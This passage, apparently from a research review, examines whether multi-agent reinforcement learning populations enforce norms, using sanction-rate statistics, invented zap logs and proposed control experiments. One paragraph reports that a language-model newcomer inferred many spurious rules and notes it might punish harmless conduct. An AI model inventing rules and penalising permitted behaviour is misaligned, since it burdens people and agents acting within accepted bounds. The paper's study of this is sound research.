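*Reading the Room* found much more copying of habits that nobody enforced. Its newcomer, a small language model, discusses exam questions with two established members of a community. If its message breaks the community's norm, the others answer "No response." and share none of their reasoning. A separate component, which can run on a larger model, rewrites the newcomer's messages to fit the norm. When individual members had unenforced habits, the setups that followed the norm best also copied the most habits. In one case the norm was to include a certain symbol, but the component described it as also requiring the words "side"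 and "velmish".

A newcomer who copies everything is sure to include whatever the group enforces, so copying everything is sensible if it has no downside. The researchers gave it one by limiting messages to 200 words and giving members long-winded habits, such as opening with a sonnet. Preschool children copy fewer pointless actions when copying has a downside, according to research the paper cites, but the models kept copying. With the strongest model, norm-following and accuracy both fell by more than half.

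The newcomer also has different evidence in the two studies. In *NormGym*, the newcomer can see other agents break the rule and receive a cross. In *Reading the Room*, the established members never break their own norm, so the newcomer has to notice that only one member has a given habit, or drop behaviors one at a time and see whether the others still respond.

A newcomer that passes every test may still infer rules that don't exist. Claude Opus 5 often ended up with four or more rules when only one was in force. Of all the rules it stated, 43 percent were spurious, and another 29 percent only repeated its instructions. In one run it correctly described a queue that bends to the left, but added a required exit route and several off-limits areas.

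This extra caution doesn't lower joint success as long as the newcomer can still reach its goals. It would matter if the newcomer also had to enforce the rules, because the newcomer would then punish agents for harmless conduct that the group accepts. *NormGym* doesn't test this, although the Knight essay argues that AI agents will need to take part in enforcement.

### Sanctions without punishers

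The software, not the other agents, hands out sanctions in *NormGym*. It compares every move with the rule and marks each violation with a cross, which is public, immediate and always correct. All but one of the agents around the newcomer follow a planning program with the rule built in, and the remaining one ignores the rule. The benchmark therefore measures how well a newcomer interprets sanctions, but it can't show whether a population would produce or maintain a norm.

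Researchers could test for a rule by placing a capable newcomer among trained agents in Clean Up or Allelopathic Harvest, where nobody knows in advance whether one exists. If the newcomer learned to predict which conduct draws a zap in new situations, the zaps would have to follow some general pattern. Failure would be weaker evidence, since even Claude Opus 5 failed almost half of the *NormGym* tests, all of which had a rule and perfect enforcement. Success wouldn't show what kind of pattern the newcomer had found. Among agents that only fight over food, it could learn never to stand next to a ripe berry, which would help it avoid zaps in any berry field.

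## Measuring whether punishment falls on particular deviations

Researchers who train a population can look for patterns in its punishments more directly than a newcomer can, because they can log every zap and what the punisher and the target had been doing. The table below sorts 1,000 zaps by body color. The numbers are invented and describe a mostly red berry field where gray agents have been eating without planting.

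| Punisher | Gray target | Red target | Green target | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray | 225 | 200 | 25 | 450 |
| Red | 240 | 120 | 60 | 420 |
| Green | 35 | 80 | 15 | 130 |
| All | 500 | 400 | 100 | 1,000 |

Half of the zaps hit gray agents, which may reflect punishment for free-riding, but agents firing at random would produce the same share if half of the agents in front of them were gray. Green agents received a tenth of the zaps, but if very few agents were green, each may have been zapped more often than a typical gray agent.

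Totals are just as misleading for comparing groups. In their 2020 study of Allelopathic Harvest, Köster and colleagues found that agents zapped more when four groups with different tastes shared a mixed field than when everyone had the same taste. When the field started as a single color, agents didn't zap at all. If we ranked these populations by total zaps, the least coordinated one would seem to have the strongest norms.

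Vinitsky and colleagues report that groups with the Classifier Norm Model zapped at least as much in total as groups without it. They checked this to rule out the possibility that the groups earned more only because they had stopped penalizing each other. But if free-riding falls while the number of zaps holds steady, either each remaining free-rider is being zapped more or more zaps are hitting agents that work. The first would suggest that the group is enforcing a rule and the second that it isn't, but the total number of zaps doesn't show which is happening.

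### From counts to rates

The bottom row of the table gives P(gray | zapped), the share of zaps that hit gray agents. A claim about enforcement needs the reverse, P(zapped | gray), which is how likely a gray agent is to receive a zap. Bayes' rule converts one into the other:

P(zapped | gray) = P(gray | zapped) × P(zapped) / P(gray)

When we compare two colors, the overall rate P(zapped) cancels out:

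P(zapped | gray) / P(zapped | red) = [P(gray | zapped) / P(red | zapped)] × [P(red) / P(gray)]

The logarithm of this ratio is log P(zapped | gray) − log P(zapped | red). It is zero if punishers treat the two colors alike, 0.69 if they zap gray agents twice as often as red ones, and −0.69 if they zap them half as often. It measures selectivity, which is how much more likely an agent is to be punished for one kind of conduct than for another, given equal opportunity.

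The plain difference between the two probabilities measures how much punishment an agent could avoid by changing what it does. Suppose one group zaps gray agents 6 percent of the time and red agents 1 percent, and another group zaps them 0.6 and 0.1 percent of the time. Both groups are equally selective, with a log difference of 1.79, but a gray agent that turns red avoids ten times as much punishment in the first group. An early version of the CNM paper reports ratios. The last version describes differences, which it calls "teaching signals" because they indicate how much punishment is avoidable.

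A group can punish heavily without being selective. *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* tests two agents labeled CNM in a small grid of colored coins. Each agent earned 1 point for any coin it collected, but if the coin was the other agent's color, the other agent lost 2 points. Both ended up punishing every action, and neither learned to collect coins. An agent that is punished whatever it does has no reason to prefer one action over another. The paper cites *The emergence of division of labor through decentralized social sanctioning* (Yaman, Leibo and colleagues, 2022) for the CNM design, rather than Vinitsky and colleagues, so it is unclear how closely these agents resembled the original CNM agents.

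At the other extreme, the log difference in *NormGym* is infinite by construction, because a hidden rule triggers every sanction and permitted moves are never sanctioned. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, also know the rules in advance, so they can use a separate judge to count the accurate and false reports that language-model agents file against each other.

### Opportunities as the denominator

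The formula does not specify what P(gray) is a share of. In the invented example, suppose it is a share of agent time, the total steps all agents spend in the game, and that gray, red and green agents account for 20, 70 and 10 percent of it. Agents then zap gray targets about 4.4 times as often per step as red ones, since (500/400) × (70/20) ≈ 4.4.

Suppose instead that gray, red and green agents are the targets in 45, 45 and 10 percent of sanctioning opportunities. The ratio is then (500/400) × (45/45) = 1.25, so the same log is only weak evidence of selective punishment.

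Both sets of shares could describe the same population. Gray agents have been eating, so they tend to be near ripe berries and other agents, while planters may work in emptier parts of the field. In the example, a gray agent spends 3.5 times as much of its time within another agent's range as a red agent does. This difference in exposure accounts for most of the 4.4.

The rate of zaps per unit of time is probably better for predicting whether agents will learn to stop free-riding, because a learning agent experiences every zap that hits it, including those that come from standing in a crowd. But this rate can't show that punishers respond to free-riding itself. Showing that requires dividing the number of zaps by the number of opportunities to zap.

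Vinitsky and colleagues don't say which denominator they used. They write that they calculated P(zapped | color) by Bayes' rule and refer to an appendix for the details, but the details aren't there. They define an opportunity there, but only to explain how they trained the classifier. They had the data to calculate rates per opportunity, and may have done so. If they used agent time instead, some of the selectivity they report could be due to differences in exposure.

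Counting frozen targets as opportunities to punish would understate the punishment rate for colors that attract many zaps. The first zap freezes its target, often right in front of the punisher, and each step on which the punisher's beam is ready would then count as another opportunity. Researchers could exclude frozen targets or count each unbroken encounter between two agents as a single opportunity.

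### Free-riding and planting the wrong color

Vinitsky and colleagues compare agents of the dominant color (the most common color in the field) with gray agents, the apparent free-riders, and separately with agents of the second most common color. In both comparisons, a positive log difference means that an agent could expect fewer zaps if it switched to the dominant color.

In the berry game, the gap between gray and dominant-color agents was larger with the classifier than without it, most clearly early in training. In Clean Up, this difference was noisier and appeared later. The classifier had an even starker effect on the gap between the second color and the dominant one, which Vinitsky and colleagues interpret as a strong force stabilizing the group's choice. They present these results as training curves. Some of the effect was to be expected, since CNM agents earn pseudoreward for punishing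 selectively.

Comparing how often agents zap planters of each color comes closer to showing that a group enforces one convention over another. A group that can't agree on red or green may still zap everyone who plants nothing, because free-riding holds back any convention. Agents that plant the second color do the same work as those that plant the dominant one and differ only in which color they support, so if others zap them more often, the group is favoring the dominant color. Competition for food is also a less obvious explanation for this difference than for the zapping of gray agents, which have just been eating.

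The choice of denominator also affects this comparison. In the invented example, agents zap green targets 1.75 times as often as red ones per unit of time, but only 1.125 times as often per opportunity.

The comparison with groups that lacked the classifier is harder to interpret. Most of those groups stayed near an even mix of colors, where the dominant color may lead by only a few berries and lose that lead at any moment. Their agents had no stable majority to defend, so we would expect a small gap even if they could punish selectively. A fairer test would start both kinds of groups in a field that is already, say, 70 percent red.

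Comparing gray agents with dominant-color agents becomes less informative as the field becomes more uniform, because eating then rarely turns an agent gray. A log sorted by color would then count many agents that have stopped planting as contributors. Researchers could instead sort the log by what each agent had planted, which they can record even though other agents can't see it. If zaps followed color more closely than what agents had planted, the group's rule would be about looking like a planter.

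Another way to check how much of the punishment depends on color would be to compare the classifier's accuracy with that of an observer who knows only the target's color. Vinitsky and colleagues' classifiers used everything in the frame and exceeded 90 percent balanced accuracy. In the invented log, an observer who knew only color and predicted a zap for every gray target would have a balanced accuracy of about 53 percent, barely better than guessing. A classifier that reached 90 percent on that log would have to be using something besides color, perhaps a nearby berry.

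### Stable berry shares

Vinitsky and colleagues also needed to show that the groups had settled on something to enforce, and they used the triangle plots of berry shares to do so. One set compares the first 200 million steps with the next 250 million, and another divides training into four windows. They say that the lack of movement away from the corners suggests an equilibrium, a state in which no agent would gain by changing its behavior alone.

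However, stable shares are weak evidence of enforcement. Köster and colleagues started some populations in an entirely yellow field, with four groups that each preferred a different color. The agents quickly learned neither to plant nor to zap. The same thing happened when every agent preferred red. On a plot of berry shares, these populations would stay in one corner even though no agent was enforcing anything.

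A field can also stop changing because agents do better by eating than by planting more of the dominant color. In the same study, this happened once that color covered about 58 percent of the field, even when all the agents liked it best. The exact figure probably depends on the version of the game, but any version in which planting takes time could have a similar plateau.

A convention can also change after a long plateau. Köster and colleagues ran a longer simulation with groups of 11, 5, 4 and 4 agents, the largest of which preferred red. Each group planted its own color at first. Green and yellow persisted for a while as secondary colors. Support for yellow then collapsed, and the agents that preferred blue switched to planting red, followed later by those that preferred yellow. Other long runs also occasionally moved from one stable state to another.

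Observing what happens after a disturbance would be more informative. If an agent turns a red berry green and others zap that agent or replant the berry, the group is maintaining the color. If nobody reacts and the berry stays green, the field was stable only because few agents were trying to change it.

### Who punishes, and whether they agree

A single agent that punishes often can make a group's punishment selective on average. Dasgupta and Musolesi describe the second-order free-rider problem, in which agents benefit from the cooperation that punishment produces but leave the burden of punishing to others. The total number of zaps can stay high even when most of the group free-rides in this way.

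One way to measure how widely agents share the punishing is to add up the squares of their shares of the zaps and take the reciprocal. If sixteen agents each fire a sixteenth of the zaps, the result is 16. If one agent fires 700 of 1,000 zaps and the other fifteen fire 20 each, it is about 2. A low result doesn't rule out a norm, since a group could rely on a few members to enforce its rules. But if those few agents also differ from the rest in whom they target, the zaps may reflect only their preferences.

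Agreement requires a breakdown by punisher. The next table adds opportunities to the invented log, with 40,000 in total.

| Punisher | Gray target | Red target | Green target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray | 225 of 9,000 (2.5%) | 200 of 8,000 (2.5%) | 25 of 1,000 (2.5%) |
| Red | 240 of 8,000 (3.0%) | 120 of 8,000 (1.5%) | 60 of 2,000 (3.0%) |
| Green | 35 of 1,000 (3.5%) | 80 of 2,000 (4.0%) | 15 of 1,000 (1.5%) |
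| All | 500 of 18,000 (2.8%) | 400 of 18,000 (2.2%) | 100 of 4,000 (2.5%) |

Red and green agents agree about free-riding, as both zap gray targets at least twice as often as agents of their own color. But they disagree about what to plant. Red agents zap green ones twice as often as red ones, and green agents zap red ones almost three times as often as green ones. Gray agents zap all colors equally often. The disagreement between red and green agents isn't visible in the bottom row, which shows only a slight tendency to zap green agents more than red ones.

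A stricter test would sort punishers by taste. When the field is turning red, an agent that prefers red benefits from stopping green planters, so it may zap them only because of its taste. If agents that prefer green also zap green planters more than red ones, taste can't be the reason. In Köster and colleagues' long run, agents similarly began to support red in their planting, against their own taste.

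A log should also record whether each punisher was a victim of the deviation or a third party, although in the berry game this requires checking the state of the field at each zap.

In Yaman and colleagues' model, individuals repeatedly choose roles, such as farmer or hunter, and a matrix sets how much someone in one role rewards or punishes someone in another. The entries start as random numbers between −6 and 6. A search procedure then makes small changes and keeps those that raise the group's average payoff minus a penalty for each additional rule. Everyone in the group uses the same matrix and nobody can decline to sanction, so agreement among punishers is built into the model. Independently trained agents could disagree about whom to punish, so agreement in a log of their zaps would be an empirical finding.

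The matrix also makes sanctions depend on roles, not on individual identity. Yaman and colleagues point out that this allows for impartial norms, in contrast to the self-serving resentment sometimes seen in other primates. Researchers can check a log for impartiality by following each agent as it changes color. If an agent is zapped the same number of times whether it is gray or red, the others may have learned to avoid or attack that specific agent.

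### Severity that the designer supplies

If a group has a rule, we might expect it to punish serious violations more harshly than minor ones, as the third parties in Zurich did. Agents can't vary the strength of a zap, but in Vinitsky and colleagues' games a second hit carries a larger penalty than the first. Researchers could compare how often a second hit follows the first when the target is a free-rider and when the target planted the wrong color, again measured per opportunity.

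*Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* reports punishments that increase with the severity of the offense. In its method, APC, each agent has a network that learns which actions by another agent would most reduce its own reward. The network gives each possible action a probability, σ, and more harmful actions get higher probabilities. An action counts as defection if its probability is above 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of actions available. The strength of the punishment is then

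*w* = σ(action taken) / σ(most harmful action)

Punishment reduces the punisher's reward by *w* times a fixed amount and the target's reward by *w* times a second fixed amount. In the paper's experiments, the two fixed amounts are equal.

In a game where agents can contribute to a common pool, the punishment strength was 1 for contributing nothing, 0.79 and 0.70 for two small contributions, and 0 for contributing in full. In a hunting game, it was 1 for hunting a hare with an added payoff reduction of 0.3, 0.54 with a reduction of 0.2, 0.36 for ordinary hare hunting, and 0 for anything else. These gradations are sensible but follow from the formula. The agents learn how much each action harms them, and the designer has already decided that punishment will increase with harm. Graded punishment in such a population is therefore not evidence that a graded norm emerged.

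The method also defines defection as harm to the punisher, so the agents punish as victims. The standard for defection is relative, as with the CNM's balanced loss. Because the probabilities average 1/*n*, at least one action counts as defection unless all actions are equally likely.

APC provides good evidence that it matters which actions are punished. Replacing the trained network with a randomly initialized one cut total reward from 24.6 to 0.01 in the coin game and from 439 to 61 in a berry-foraging game. The agents had the same formula, costs and fines, but no longer aimed the fines at harmful actions.

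APC agents also punish less when punishment isn't working. Each agent divides the past into time windows and lowers its probability of punishing according to the share of windows in which the target's defections didn't decline. If punishment failed in nine of ten windows, the agent punishes only one defection in ten. Its rate of punishment would therefore fall for a target that keeps defecting, although it still classifies the same actions as defection. Agents that learn by trial and error might also stop punishing targets that never change, so researchers should check whether a low rate comes from a few such targets.

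### Differences between populations

The relevant sample size is the number of independently trained populations, which was at most 20 per condition in the CNM study and five in the APC study. With 40,000 opportunities in a log, even a small difference in rates can look statistically significant, but those opportunities come from agents that learned together, and another population might have learned something else.

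Averages across populations can hide large differences between them. An average ratio of 1.25 could mean that all 20 populations are slightly selective, or that five zap gray agents twice as often as red ones and fifteen don't discriminate. Averaging by color name can also hide selectivity, because if ten populations punished green planters and ten punished red planters, the average would show none. Vinitsky and colleagues avoid this by comparing the dominant color with the second most common one, whichever colors those are.

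Differences in what populations punish can be evidence of a convention, since a convention could have turned out differently. If some populations consistently punish planting green and others planting red, in otherwise identical games, the explanation probably lies in each population's own history. If every population punishes the same conduct, the payoffs of the game may be enough to explain it.

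### When nobody deviates

All of these measures fail when nobody breaks the rule. If nobody plants green, there are no green planters to punish, and P(zapped | green) is zero divided by zero. For example, the logs from the single-color populations in Köster and colleagues' study contain no zaps and no planting, so we can't tell whether the agents would have punished a green planter.

Rare deviations are almost as uninformative. If agents zap green planters at 3 percent of opportunities and the log contains only ten such opportunities, it has a 74 percent chance of containing no zaps. Researchers would need about a hundred opportunities to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one zap, and many more to estimate a ratio.

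In Yaman and colleagues' model, a researcher could look up the missing rate in the matrix, which can contain a rule about how farmers treat soldiers even when there are no soldiers. In practice, though, the search procedure deletes rules that nobody uses. A trained neural network has no such entry, so researchers have to introduce the deviation themselves. They could stop the agents from learning and add a scripted visitor that plants green in a red field. *Melting Pot 2.0* already has a scenario with two visitors that may plant the wrong color.

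Such a test needs a second scripted visitor that moves the same way but plants red, because agents might zap any stranger. If the residents haven't seen a green agent for a long time, they might also zap the green visitor just because it looks unfamiliar. A third visitor in a color that has no meaning in the game would help rule this out. Researchers could repeat the test with copies of the residents saved at different points in training, as in the poisonous-berry study. A population that punished green planters halfway through training but ignores them at the end may have lost its ability to enforce the rule while everyone was obeying it.

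## Separating enforcement from aggression and competition

Agents can zap one kind of target more often per opportunity than another without enforcing any rule. Their zaps may be generic aggression, meaning punishing acts that don't depend on what the target has done or that serve only to win resources. Suppose the agents in a berry field ignore color and zap 10 percent of targets that have a ripe berry beside them, because a frozen rival can't take the berry, and 1 percent of other targets. Gray agents have just eaten and tend to be near food, so half of them are next to a ripe berry, compared with a tenth of red agents.

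| | Gray target | Red target |
|---|---|---|
| Ripe berry beside the target | 50 of 500 (10%) | 10 of 100 (10%) |
| No ripe berry beside the target | 5 of 500 (1%) | 9 of 900 (1%) |
| All opportunities | 55 of 1,000 (5.5%) | 19 of 1,000 (1.9%) |

Gray agents receive almost three times as many zaps per opportunity, so a researcher who sorted the log only by color would probably conclude that the group punishes free-riding.

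Vinitsky and colleagues acknowledge that their agents can zap for instrumental reasons, such as winning a contested berry, and that their classifiers may at first have picked up only this kind of zapping.

If agents do zap for food, the payoffs suggest they should do it mainly around berries that the target is about to eat. An evenly mixed field in the CNM berry game produces about 0.12 ripe berries per step for sixteen agents to share. Freezing a randomly chosen rival for 25 steps therefore leaves about 0.19 extra berries for the other fifteen agents, or 0.0125 each. Taking a berry that the target was about to eat is worth eighty times as much. An agent gains almost nothing from simply having fewer active rivals, unless it can keep a patch of the field to itself.

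### Conventions that formed better without the beam

The best evidence that zaps can work against a convention comes from Köster and colleagues' 2020 study of Allelopathic Harvest. Their version has 24 agents and 685 berry plants, which start each episode evenly divided among five colors. By default, four equal groups of agents each prefer a different color, and nobody prefers the fifth. A zap removes its target for 200 steps, and the beam takes 200 steps to recharge, so an agent that never missed could keep one rival out of the game almost permanently.

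Agents agreed on a color more thoroughly when the researchers disabled the beam. They measured agreement by the entropy of the berry colors, which is higher when the colors are more evenly mixed. With natural logarithms, entropy is 1.61 for five equally common colors, about 1.26 if one color covers 58 percent of the field and the others split the rest equally, and 0 for a single color. Averaged over several runs, it was lower without the beam. If the zaps had been maintaining a shared convention, removing them should have reduced agreement.

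Two other comparisons suggest what the zaps were for. In the first, Köster and colleagues added walls that divided the map into four quadrants, connected only in the middle, and agents zapped each other more. The researchers point out that walls make zaps harder to escape and force agents to compete for local berries. Either effect could explain the increase, and neither is related to a rule about planting.

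In the other comparison, which varies the starting field and the agents' tastes, agents zapped more when food was scarcer. They zapped most and ate the fewest berries in the mixed field with rival tastes. With a shared taste they ate more and zapped less, and in fields that started as a single color they ate the most and didn't zap at all.

We would expect this if agents were competing for food. *Emergent Resource Exchange and Tolerated Theft Behavior using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Garbus and Pollack, 2023) describes a similar idea from research on food sharing among animals, called "tolerated theft", in which an animal with plenty of food lets others take some because it isn't worth defending. An agent surrounded by ripe berries likewise has no reason to use a turn to fire the beam.

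However, food was scarcer in the settings where agents disagreed about what to plant. The single-color field had the most food, but nobody there planted a rival color, so a group with a strict rule against such planting wouldn't have zapped anyone either. In the mixed field, each of the four groups could have been enforcing its own rule, with agents that prefer red zapping green planters and vice versa. Disabling the beam would help the population agree in that case too, because it would stop the groups from removing each other's planters. The results are therefore strong evidence that zaps weren't supporting a population-wide convention, but they don't show whether agents were fighting over berries or over what to plant.

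It is also unclear how far the result applies to the CNM study, where a first hit only freezes its target for 25 steps. Agents in that study also earn pseudoreward for zapping whatever their classifiers label as disapproved, an incentive that Köster and colleagues' agents lacked.

### When aggression helps the group

Disabling the beam had the opposite effect in an earlier game. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017), agents harvest apples that grow back faster when more apples remain nearby. If agents take every apple in an area, nothing grows there for the rest of the episode. Agents can fire a beam that removes its target for 25 steps. Neither agent gains or loses points directly, so the shooter loses only the time it spends chasing and aiming.

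The agents went through three stages. For about 900 episodes, apples were plentiful, and the agents learned to find them and to stop using the beam. Then they became so efficient that they emptied the field about halfway through each episode, and at the low point they collected less than half as many apples as when they had acted at random. From about episode 1,500, they learned to tag other agents to stop them from taking scarce apples, and gradually did so even when apples were more abundant.

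As the fighting spread, the group's total harvest recovered and ended slightly above its original level. Removing agents left fewer to harvest the apples, which gave the apples time to grow back. For example, one hit every five steps would keep five agents out of the game on average. In a similar experiment without the beam, agents harvested much less sustainably.

Perolat and colleagues also ran an experiment in which only one of twelve agents could use the beam. That agent learned to keep the others out of a territory. It covered a smaller part of the map than they did and collected more apples. Because it had the area to itself, it benefited from leaving enough apples to regrow. In other runs, the researchers varied the map and found that rewards were more unequal where agents could more easily exclude each other.

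Only the agent that benefited from the territory defended it, and no third party could have helped, although an observer might take the territory for property and the tagging for punishment of trespassers. The results also show that zapping's effect on the group is a poor guide to its purpose. In this game, fighting over food raised the total harvest, and the harvest fell when the researchers removed the beam, even though nobody was enforcing a limit on how much an agent could take.

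### More reward without fewer zaps

The CNM groups also earned more than groups without the classifier, though their total zaps were about the same in Allelopathic Harvest and higher in Clean Up. Vinitsky and colleagues conclude that the improvement must come from changes in how agents use zaps.

This is plausible because agents have less reason to fight over each berry when the field has more of them, so competitive zaps should have declined. If the total stayed the same, other zaps must have replaced them. The explanation from Perolat and colleagues' game also doesn't apply here, because the growth of berries and apples in the CNM games doesn't depend on how many ripe ones agents leave behind. Removing an agent therefore doesn't protect future growth, and that agent can't plant or clean while it is out of the game.

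But the totals can't show what changed, partly because they combine first hits with second hits, which take 10 points from the target. If 100 zaps each hit a different unmarked agent, the targets lose 2,500 steps in total and no points. If they instead hit 50 unmarked agents twice each, with the second hit coming after the target can move again, the targets still lose 2,500 steps but also lose 500 points. A group could therefore earn more with the same number of zaps just by spreading them across more agents, without becoming any more likely to hit free-riders.

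The pseudoreward may also explain why total zapping didn't fall. An endorsed zap earns 0.2 in Allelopathic Harvest, much less than a berry, but 1.0 in Clean Up, as much as an apple. This could be why zapping rose only in Clean Up. Vinitsky and colleagues' other measurements, such as the gap in zap rates between gray and dominant-color agents, are better evidence than the totals that agents changed whom they zapped, though they don't show whether a ripe berry was nearby.

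Köster and colleagues' results suggest also comparing the CNM groups with ordinary agents that have no beam. The groups without the classifier may have done poorly partly because their members kept removing each other. If so, a classifier that merely discouraged them from zapping agents at work would raise returns by reducing this harm, even if no free-rider learned anything from being zapped. This would be the simpler explanation if ordinary agents without a beam did as well as the CNM groups. Vinitsky and colleagues don't report such a comparison.

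### Fines and reputation in Clean Up

Another version of the ticketing study shows how cooperation in a game with punishment can improve for other reasons. In *Deep reinforcement learning models the emergent dynamics of human cooperation*, McKee, Hughes and colleagues (2021) compared groups of five in two conditions. In the identifiable condition, players could see how much each of the others had cleaned. In the anonymous condition, people saw only their own contribution level and couldn't tell the other players apart, and agents received information only about others within nine cells.

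The agents had a built-in penalty meant to represent concern for reputation. Each agent lost 2.4 to 3.0 internal reward for every unit its recent cleaning fell below the group average, and 0.16 to 0.20 for every unit above it. The researchers trained separate agents for each condition and tested 24 groups of them per condition, in seven episodes each. The 24 groups of people played seven episodes in both conditions. The table gives averages per episode.

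| | Agents, anonymous | Agents, identifiable | People, anonymous | People, identifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps spent cleaning, whole group | 299 | 422 | 337 | 396 |
| Points earned, whole group | 339 | 604 | 982 | 1,227 |
| Turn-taking (0 = one player enters the river every time, 1 = full rotation) | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.62 |

Players could fine each other in both conditions, so the availability of fines can't explain the difference. Turn-taking statistically accounted for about 47 percent of the increase in agents' earnings and 29 percent of the increase in people's. One direct cause for the agents is that a free-rider loses internal reward when it can see what everyone else has cleaned, whether or not anyone fines it.

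Fines may still have contributed. Players who can see who has cleaned can aim their fines better, and the threat of a well-aimed fine could work even if few players were fined. McKee and colleagues' main results don't include who fined whom, so we can't tell. Running the identifiable condition without the ticketing tool would test whether fines contributed.

Summarizing research on Clean Up, Garbus and Pollack write more confidently that agents learn to punish free-riders when the beam is combined with reputation or one of three other systems, and that this lets them overcome the dilemma. At least for reputation, the published results are stronger evidence that agents overcome the dilemma than that they do so by punishing free-riders.

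### People who punish cooperators

The punisher can't use what a fine takes from its target, so competition for resources is a less likely motive for fining than for zapping. But people don't always aim costly punishment at free-riders. Much of the evidence comes from public goods games. In the standard version that McKee and colleagues describe, four people get 20 tokens each and decide how many to contribute. The experimenter multiplies the contributions by 1.6 and divides the result equally among the four. A contributor therefore loses a net 0.6 tokens for each token contributed, while each of the other three gains 0.4, including anyone who later punishes the contributor.

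*Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008) reports public goods experiments with 16 comparable pools of participants around the world. In some pools, people punished only low contributors, while in others they punished high contributors as much as low ones. According to a summary of the study, *Anti-social Punishment*, the option to punish had no effect on contributions in seven of the pools: Minsk, Samara, Dnipropetrovsk, Muscat, Istanbul, Riyadh and Athens. Herrmann and colleagues found that weak norms of civic cooperation and weak rule of law in a country predicted more punishment of cooperators.

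These people might have been retaliating for earlier punishment, trying to come out ahead of the others, or expressing disapproval of conspicuous generosity. Only the last motive would involve a shared standard, probably the opposite of the one an experimenter would expect. So even when punishing lowers the punisher's own payoff and wins them no resources, an observer can't assume that the punishment supports cooperation.

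*Understanding and addressing cultural variation in costly antisocial punishment* lists Zurich with Boston, Melbourne and Chengdu among the places where participants quickly took the chance to benefit each other. Fehr and Fischbacher's experiments, the human model for inferring norms from punishment, were therefore run in a city where people seem to have mostly punished those an outsider would expect them to. But the experiments used a different game with anonymous, one-time interactions, so we can't say what the results would have been in Athens or Muscat.

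Agents may punish cooperators for simpler reasons. In Dasgupta and Musolesi's simulations, an agent that punishes a cooperator loses 10 points and 3 units of reputation and gains nothing, so doing so is almost certainly a mistake. Dasgupta and Musolesi warn that where agents choose partners by reputation, they might also punish rivals to look better by comparison. That can't happen in their own game, because punishment changes only the punisher's reputation. In Clean Up and Allelopathic Harvest, by contrast, zapping a cooperator can bring an immediate reward, since even the agent that plants the most may be standing next to a ripe berry that the zapper could eat.

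### Controls and what they would show

Several experiments could help separate enforcement from competition. The table gives what each explanation predicts and whether anyone has run the experiment.

| Control | If agents zap to get food | If agents zap to enforce a rule | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disable the beam | The group agrees on a color as well as before, or better, unless fewer agents means more food | Free-riding and planting of rival colors increase | Run by Perolat and colleagues and Köster and colleagues; proposal for the CNM games |
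| Remove competition for food | Zapping stops | Zapping continues | Run in part in the poisonous-berry game; proposal for Allelopathic Harvest |
| Compare zaps with and without a ripe berry nearby | Gray and red targets get equal treatment in each case | Gray targets get more zaps in both cases | Proposal |
| Change an agent's color but not its conduct | Zaps stay the same | Zaps follow the new color | Proposal |
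| Make zapping costly | Agents stop when a zap costs more than it wins | Agents continue if something else repays them | Run with fines in Clean Up, in the prisoner's dilemma and in the poisonous-berry game; proposal for the CNM games |
| Test an agent alone with one target | With no food in the room, it leaves the target alone | It zaps targets of the offending color | Run with marked targets in the poisonous-berry game; proposal for Allelopathic Harvest |

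Disabling the beam shows how zaps affect the group, but not necessarily why agents fire them. If agents fight over berries and the losers are mostly gray, being gray becomes a disadvantage, and agents may learn to plant more as a side effect. Disabling the beam would then increase free-riding, just as it would if agents had been enforcing a rule. Köster and colleagues disabled the beam during training, so their agents never learned to expect zaps. Disabling it instead in a trained population that keeps learning would show whether the threat of zaps had kept agents planting.

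The poisonous-berry game comes closest to removing competition for food. Berries were plentiful, and in the condition without rules agents learned not to zap. But they also lost 20 points for firing, so abundance may not explain why. In Allelopathic Harvest, researchers could start with a field of mixed colors and agents that prefer different colors, as Köster and colleagues did, but make berries of every color ripen quickly. If agents stopped zapping, they had probably been fighting over food. If they kept zapping those who planted other colors, the fight was probably over what to plant.

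For CNM agents, removing competition would be most informative before the classifier freezes. Once a classifier has learned to disapprove of gray agents, the pseudoreward will keep agents zapping them however much food there is. Making food plentiful from the start would show whether a rule against free-riding can form without competition for berries to trigger it.

Comparing zaps with and without a ripe berry in view requires no new training, because the record of sanctions already includes what each punisher saw. In the example at the start of this section, separating the two cases makes the difference between gray and red targets disappear. A difference that remained when no ripe berry was in view would be much harder to attribute to competition, although an agent guarding a territory, like the one in Perolat and colleagues' experiment, might zap intruders before there was anything to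 eat. Researchers could check for this by seeing whether the punisher keeps returning to the same area.

Changing a target's color would show whether agents respond to the color itself or to something correlated with it, such as the target's position. The simplest method is to take a recorded sequence of frames, repaint the target in each, and compare the trained network's probability of zapping in the original and repainted versions. The CNM agents' behavior already hints that color matters. Early on, they recolored berries to avoid looking like free-riders, which would make little sense if being gray had no disadvantage.

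Even so, an agent may be able to tell from the color gray that a rival is looking for food, whereas a red agent may be about to plant. Zapping gray agents would then be a good competitive strategy. The test would be more convincing if the researchers also removed the ripe berries from the frames.

A penalty of slightly more than 2 points per zap would remove the incentive for CNM agents to fight over any single berry. But it would also be more than ten times the pseudoreward for an endorsed zap, so agents would stop punishing free-riders too. A better approach might be to make every zap destroy the ripe berries next to its target. The punisher would then gain no food but would still earn the 0.2 pseudoreward, so agents should zap less often to get food but continue to punish disapproved conduct.

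Finally, researchers could place a saved copy of an agent in a small room with a single gray, red or green target, with and without a ripe berry. These six combinations would be enough to test the effects of color and food separately, and researchers could repeat each as often as they liked. The poisonous-berry study used only a marked target, so it couldn't compare agents' responses to different kinds of conduct.

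Habit could still make the results misleading. Köster and colleagues point out that model-free agents don't change their behavior immediately when an outcome loses its value and have to relearn it from experience. An agent that learned to zap gray rivals near food may therefore zap a gray target in an empty room, where it has nothing to gain. Letting the copy keep learning in the room would help, because a habit reinforced only by berries should fade there. An ordinary agent that had learned to zap free-riders because the field later improved would also lose the habit, since nothing grows in the room. A CNM agent would still receive the pseudoreward, so continued zapping would at least show that it no longer needed food as a reason to zap.

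## Deciding whether a pattern of sanctions amounts to a norm

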